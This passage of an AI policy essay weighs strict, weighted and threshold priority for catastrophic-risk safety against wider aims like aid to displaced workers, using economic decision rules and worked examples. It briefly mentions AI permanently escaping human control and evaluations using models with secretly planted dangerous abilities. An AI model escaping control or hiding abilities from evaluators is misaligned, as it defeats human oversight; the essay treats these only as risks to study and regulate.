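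An official who follows strict priority spends everything on reducing the risk by a tenth of a point, however large W is. When she has finished, the risk is still above 1%. If her rule forbids any work on the wider aims until the risk reaches the threshold, she has to leave her staff idle instead of letting them help anyone, which is absurd. A milder rule forbids only sacrificing safety for a lower aim, so staff who can do nothing more for safety could work on the wider aims. But she could almost always find one more safety test or study for them to do. New models also push the risk back up, so she may need her whole staff just to keep it at 1.4%.

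An official who follows weighted priority chooses the tenth of a point only if

0.001 × C > W, or C > 1,000 × W,

where C is the cost of the catastrophe. If W is $50 billion, the catastrophe would have to cost more than $50 trillion, which is equivalent to five million deaths at $10 million each. For the first program, C had to exceed only 200 × W, because that program cut the risk by five times as much. An official who expects a catastrophe costing $20 trillion would therefore have paid for the inspectors but would now turn to the wider aims.

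Giving safety weighted priority doesn't always end the wait for other goals, though. At $10 million per death, the deaths of all eight billion people alive would cost $80,000 trillion, so an official who expects extinction would value cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point at $80 trillion. He would postpone help for workers almost as long as a colleague who gives safety strict priority.

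He could also make the opposite mistake. Ayres (1986) warns that formal methods of maximizing utility can lead governments to choose policies that fail to prevent catastrophes they could have avoided fairly cheaply. In a calculation like the one above, a precaution's value is proportional to the estimated risk reduction, so an estimate that is ten times too low makes the precaution look ten times less valuable than it is. Because estimates of AI risk are so poor, a sensible official would take the cheapest precautions even when their estimated cost slightly exceeds their estimated benefit.

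### Roy's and Telser's rules

Investors also have to decide what to do when no option is safe enough. In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed that they choose the option with the lowest chance of disaster, such as bankruptcy. A later *Comment* on safety-first investing describes the goal of his approach as economic survival. In *Safety First and Hedging* (1955), Telser instead proposed that investors set a limit on the chance of disaster, then choose the option with the highest expected return within that limit.

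Economists have applied similar rules to farming. *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers* (Roumasset, 2023) describes families who might have to sell the water buffalo that prepares their land after a bad harvest, and might then lose the land. The table shows three choices for such a family, with invented numbers.

| Planting | Chance of disaster | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
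| Old rice, no fertilizer | 4% | $300 |
| New rice, some fertilizer | 6% | $500 |
| New rice, heavy fertilizer | 12% | $700 |

A farmer who follows Roy plants the old rice. One who follows Telser, with a 10% limit on the chance of disaster, plants the new rice with some fertilizer, which earns more and stays within the limit. If a drought is likely, the chances of disaster for the three options rise to 14%, 15% and 25%. The farmer who follows Roy still plants the old rice, but the one who follows Telser has no permitted option, because all three exceed the limit.

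Roumasset fills this gap by ranking options on safety first, but giving no credit for reducing the chance of disaster below an acceptable limit. An option's safety score is 1 − max(α, *F*), where *F* is its chance of disaster and α is the limit. All options within the limit get the same score, so the farmer chooses the most profitable of them, as Telser would. If no option is within the limit, he chooses the safest, as Roy would.

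Governments choosing between AI policies face a very similar problem, although none of these rules was designed for them. Roumasset's rule is the milder version of strict priority with a threshold. Under it, the government would have to spend everything on reducing the risk from 1.5% to 1.4%, just as the farmer would have to accept a lower profit to reduce his risk from 15% to 14%. Roy's rule is even more demanding, since a government that followed it would keep putting safety first at a risk of 0.9% or 0.1%.

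Under Telser's rule, the government would learn only that no option meets its standard. That neither permits it to turn to the wider aims nor requires a halt to AI development. The government has to find a new option, accept a higher limit or adopt another rule. An investor can usually keep his money in the bank until something safer comes along, but a government can wait only if it can stop companies from building new models.

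These rules also can't show that safety and the other aims conflict. When Roumasset applied his model to rice farming in the Philippines, he rejected the common view that fear of loss kept farmers from using fertilizer. A government should likewise check whether the people who would help displaced workers could reduce the risk of catastrophe instead.

### Rawls's condition

Rawls (1981) says in *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority* that the priority of liberty is required only under "reasonably favorable conditions", meaning that a society could effectively establish the basic liberties if it had the political will. These conditions depend on the society's culture, its experience of running institutions and its level of economic development, which need not be especially high.

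The priority of liberty still applies in a country that could hold free elections but whose leaders refuse to, because whether conditions are favorable does not depend on political will. Rawls adds that part of the political task is to help create that will where it is missing.

Rawls would not let a government trade away liberty for ordinary economic gains, even under unfavorable conditions. He would let it restrict the basic liberties only as far as necessary to prepare for a time when everyone can enjoy them. A poor country with no trained judges might have to delay some legal rights while it trains judges, but it could not delay those rights just to build a more profitable port.

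Rawls gave priority to liberty, and protection from catastrophe may not deserve the same status. He ranked the liberties first partly because they secure people's standing as free and equal citizens. A constitution can also give everyone the same right to vote, whereas the risk of catastrophe is a matter of degree. Rawls doubted that a strict ranking could be exactly right in general, but defended it as a useful approximation under special conditions.

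If his condition does carry over to AI, it helps the wider aims less than it may seem to. A government that can't reach the baseline because companies lobby against it would have to keep strict priority and try to win the argument. If nobody knows how to test models well enough, the government could relax the priority, but mainly for work that would help it reach the baseline later. Training evaluators would qualify, but help for the clerk would qualify only if it also served that purpose, for example by keeping voters willing to support a long safety program. Justifying help for displaced workers for their own sake would take a different argument.

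### The theorem of the second best

In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when one condition for the best outcome can't be met, meeting the others may no longer be desirable.

Suppose a chemical company has no competitors, and each ton it produces does $4 of damage to a river. Production costs $2 a ton, and the company can sell *Q* tons at a price of 10 − *Q* dollars each. Economists would usually want competition, so that customers don't overpay, and a tax of $4 a ton, so that the company pays for the damage. With both, the price would be $6 and customers would buy 4 tons. After production costs and damage, the benefit to society from *Q* tons is 4*Q* − *Q*²/2 dollars, which is $8 at 4 tons.

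If the government can't impose the tax, the monopoly is useful. The company's profit is (8 − *Q*) × *Q*, which is highest when it sells 4 tons, the best amount for society. If the government introduces competition without the tax, the price falls to $2, customers buy 8 tons, and the benefit falls from $8 to zero. Competition normally makes people better off, but here it makes them worse off because there is no tax.

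Lipsey and Lancaster were writing about economics, but something similar could happen with AI. Suppose a government can regulate the models companies run on their own computers but not the open models anyone can download. A thousand businesses use company-run AI agents, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious accident a year, or one accident a year on average. A strict new rule would halve that chance but make the agents slower and more expensive. Some businesses would switch to open models, which have a 1 in 200 chance. If 50 switched, the average would fall to 0.475 + 0.25 = 0.725 accidents a year. If 200 did, it would rise to 0.4 + 1 = 1.4. The rule would increase accidents if more than 111 businesses switched.

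*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* extends the theorem from economic policies to the principles that people want governments to follow. The baseline-first view combines two such principles, that governments should reach the baseline and that they should postpone wider aims until they do. The main reason to postpone the wider aims is to help reach the baseline, so if nobody can reach it, postponing them may no longer serve its purpose.

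Partial protection may still be useful, since it might lower the risk from 1.5% to 1.4%. The theorem of the second best shows only that governments can't assume that each step toward an unattainable standard is an improvement. It doesn't show that partial protection is useless or that the wider aims should then go first. *Theory of Second Best*, an encyclopedia entry, points out that whether a step helps depends on how the parts of an economy affect one another. If the 1.4% already takes every side effect into account, the theorem adds nothing, and the choice again depends on how officials weigh safety against the wider aims.

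*Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* dismisses much of the theorem's use in policy analysis as filling "imaginary economic boxes". This warning is useful because a lobbyist could cite the theorem against almost any safety rule. Legislators should ask the lobbyist for evidence of how many businesses would switch to open models.

### Has the baseline not been reached yet, or can it not be reached?

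A government that is likely to reach the baseline in three years has a good reason to delay its broader goals for part of that time, but a government that can never reach it does not. A government may be unable to tell for years which situation it is in.

One sign that the baseline may be out of reach is that each new effort reduces the risk by much less than the one before. Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at 2%, and the government's program cuts it by 0.5 percentage points in the first year, 0.1 in the second and 0.02 in the third. If each cut continues to be a fifth of the previous one, the total will never exceed 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.625 points, so the chance will never fall below about 1.4%. If each cut is instead four-fifths of the previous one, the government will reach 1% in the third year. These projections apply only to current methods, since a new method of testing could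 change either pattern.

Real estimates of AI risk are far too rough to show a change of 0.02 points, or even half a point, so officials would have to rely on things they can count. They could give evaluators models with secretly planted dangerous abilities and record how many the evaluators catch, or place fake orders for dangerous DNA and record how many suppliers refuse them. If results stay flat for several years while budgets grow, the current methods have probably reached their limit.

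To judge whether a baseline is out of reach, the reason it hasn't been met is usually better evidence than the trend. If one company has met the standard and its rivals haven't, the standard is attainable and the rivals need more pressure to meet it. If the only obstacle is a shortage of inspectors or votes, or a need for national security agencies to help companies protect their model weights, the baseline is not yet met, but that doesn't make it unreachable.

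Some failures are permanent, such as the release of an open model that can help people design a pathogen. A baseline that includes the danger from that model may stay out of reach, but a government could still meet a baseline that covers only the danger added by new models. It would then have to rely on other defenses against the model already released.

Independent experts should judge whether the baseline can be reached, because most other people have a stake in the answer. Companies benefit if everyone believes the baseline is impossible, while a safety agency keeps its budget as long as success seems a few years away. Officials can make excuses harder by stating in advance what results they expect by what date, and what they will conclude if they don't get them.

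A government that can't tell whether the baseline is attainable can still build up its capacity to regulate. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock want governments to start preparing because institutions take a long time to build. Governments would gather information, protect whistleblowers and learn to test models, without yet imposing heavy rules. This work is useful either way. But Winter and Bullock also claim that virtually anything governments can do to improve the odds, even marginally, will be worth doing. Acting on that claim would bring back the postponement problem, because governments can always do something more to improve the odds.

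### Fallback policies

A government that has missed its baseline could relax the threshold and accept a 1.4% chance of catastrophe instead of 1%. Officials could then go back to weighing further safety against other goods, and companies would have a standard they could meet instead of one that everyone breaks and soon ignores. But a risk does not become tolerable just because it is difficult to reduce. Companies would also learn that they can get a weaker limit by failing to meet the current one. Relaxing the threshold is easiest to justify if the original figure was a guess, and hardest if the public chose it because it considered any higher risk unacceptable.

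The government could instead halt development until companies can meet the threshold. The lowest attainable risk may be 1.4% only because companies keep building new models. Britain's safety regulator would not let a chemical plant run above the limit just because its owners had done their best. This is a strong argument for anyone who believes the danger is extinction.

Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, are sympathetic to a long ban on advanced AI but describe several ways it could go wrong. A ban on deploying AI, passed before workers felt threatened, would have weak support and probably would not stop research. Investors could keep paying for better models while working to overturn the ban. If they succeeded, companies would release very capable models all at once, which might be more dangerous than releasing them gradually and would put more people out of work.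 A ban lasting decades could also delay safety research unless it clearly exempted that research.

Sterri and Skjelbred would use job losses to win lasting support for a ban. They suggest that safety advocates might let automation proceed quickly, or even speed it up, and oppose measures that soften its effects, so that angry workers around the world demand an end to frontier research. This would deliberately delay the wider aims. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that the plan is ethically dubious and that mass unemployment could bring authoritarians to power, increase the risk of war and give more skilled people a motive to misuse AI. They reply that automation is normally a permissible way to harm workers, since it benefits nearly everyone in the long run. But a company that automates to cut costs isn't trying to make its former employees suffer, whereas this plan depends on their suffering.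 It would also probably fail if workers found out. Even governments that want a ban should reject the plan.

**Shifting to resilience and recovery** is more promising, at least for some dangers. A pathogen causes a catastrophe only if someone releases it and the response then fails. Suppose the chance of a release in a decade is 3% and the response would fail half the time. The chance of catastrophe is then 1.5%. Better controls on AI models might cut the chance of a release to 2.8%, and so the chance of catastrophe to 1.4%. If the government instead stockpiled masks and sped up vaccine production so that the response failed only a third of the time, the chance of catastrophe would fall to 1%, which meets the government's threshold.

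The thesis *How safe is safe enough?* similarly argues that the series of defenses from prevention to emergency response is at least as strong as its strongest defense, so governments don't always have to strengthen a weak one. That assumes the strongest defense works on its own. None does if AI permanently escapes human control, because nobody can vaccinate people against that or rebuild after extinction. Resilience can therefore replace part of a baseline that covers pandemics and cyberattacks, but very little of one that covers permanent loss of control.

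A government could also **set a time limit** on the priority of safety. After three years, say, the wider aims would go ahead whether or not it had reached the baseline. People who need help would know how long they had to wait, and agencies could prepare programs in the meantime. But any date is somewhat arbitrary, and companies that dislike safety rules might try to stall until it arrives. To leave them little to gain, the rules and inspectors should stay in place after that date, and safety should lose only its first claim on new staff and committee time. Three years is also too long for a teenager in crisis, so the most urgent protections should not have to wait.

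The last option is to **reserve a fixed share of capacity** for the wider aims from the start. Suppose the program that cuts the risk from 2.0% to 1.5% takes 100 people 24 months. If 20 of them work on chatbots and jobs instead, the other 80 need 30 months. The program reduces the risk by 0.05 percentage points a year, so a six-month delay adds 0.025 points to the chance of catastrophe. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the expected loss is $2.5 billion. If the 20 people can start programs worth $5 billion a year two years earlier, the gain is $10 billion. The fixed share does more harm than good only if the catastrophe would cost more than $40 trillion.

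Many people who fear AI think it would do far more harm than that, and they could reasonably object to the delay. But the calculation assumes that all 100 people could do either job, and the safety program would lose little without its labor economists.

The government can also set a fixed share for broader goals without knowing whether the baseline is attainable. Doing so delays the baseline slightly if it is attainable, but spares the student and the clerk a pointless wait if it isn't. The government could start with 20% and raise the share after three years if tests with planted models and fake DNA orders show no progress. It should reserve people as well as money, because a budget for auditing chatbots achieves little if everyone who can do the audits is testing frontier models.
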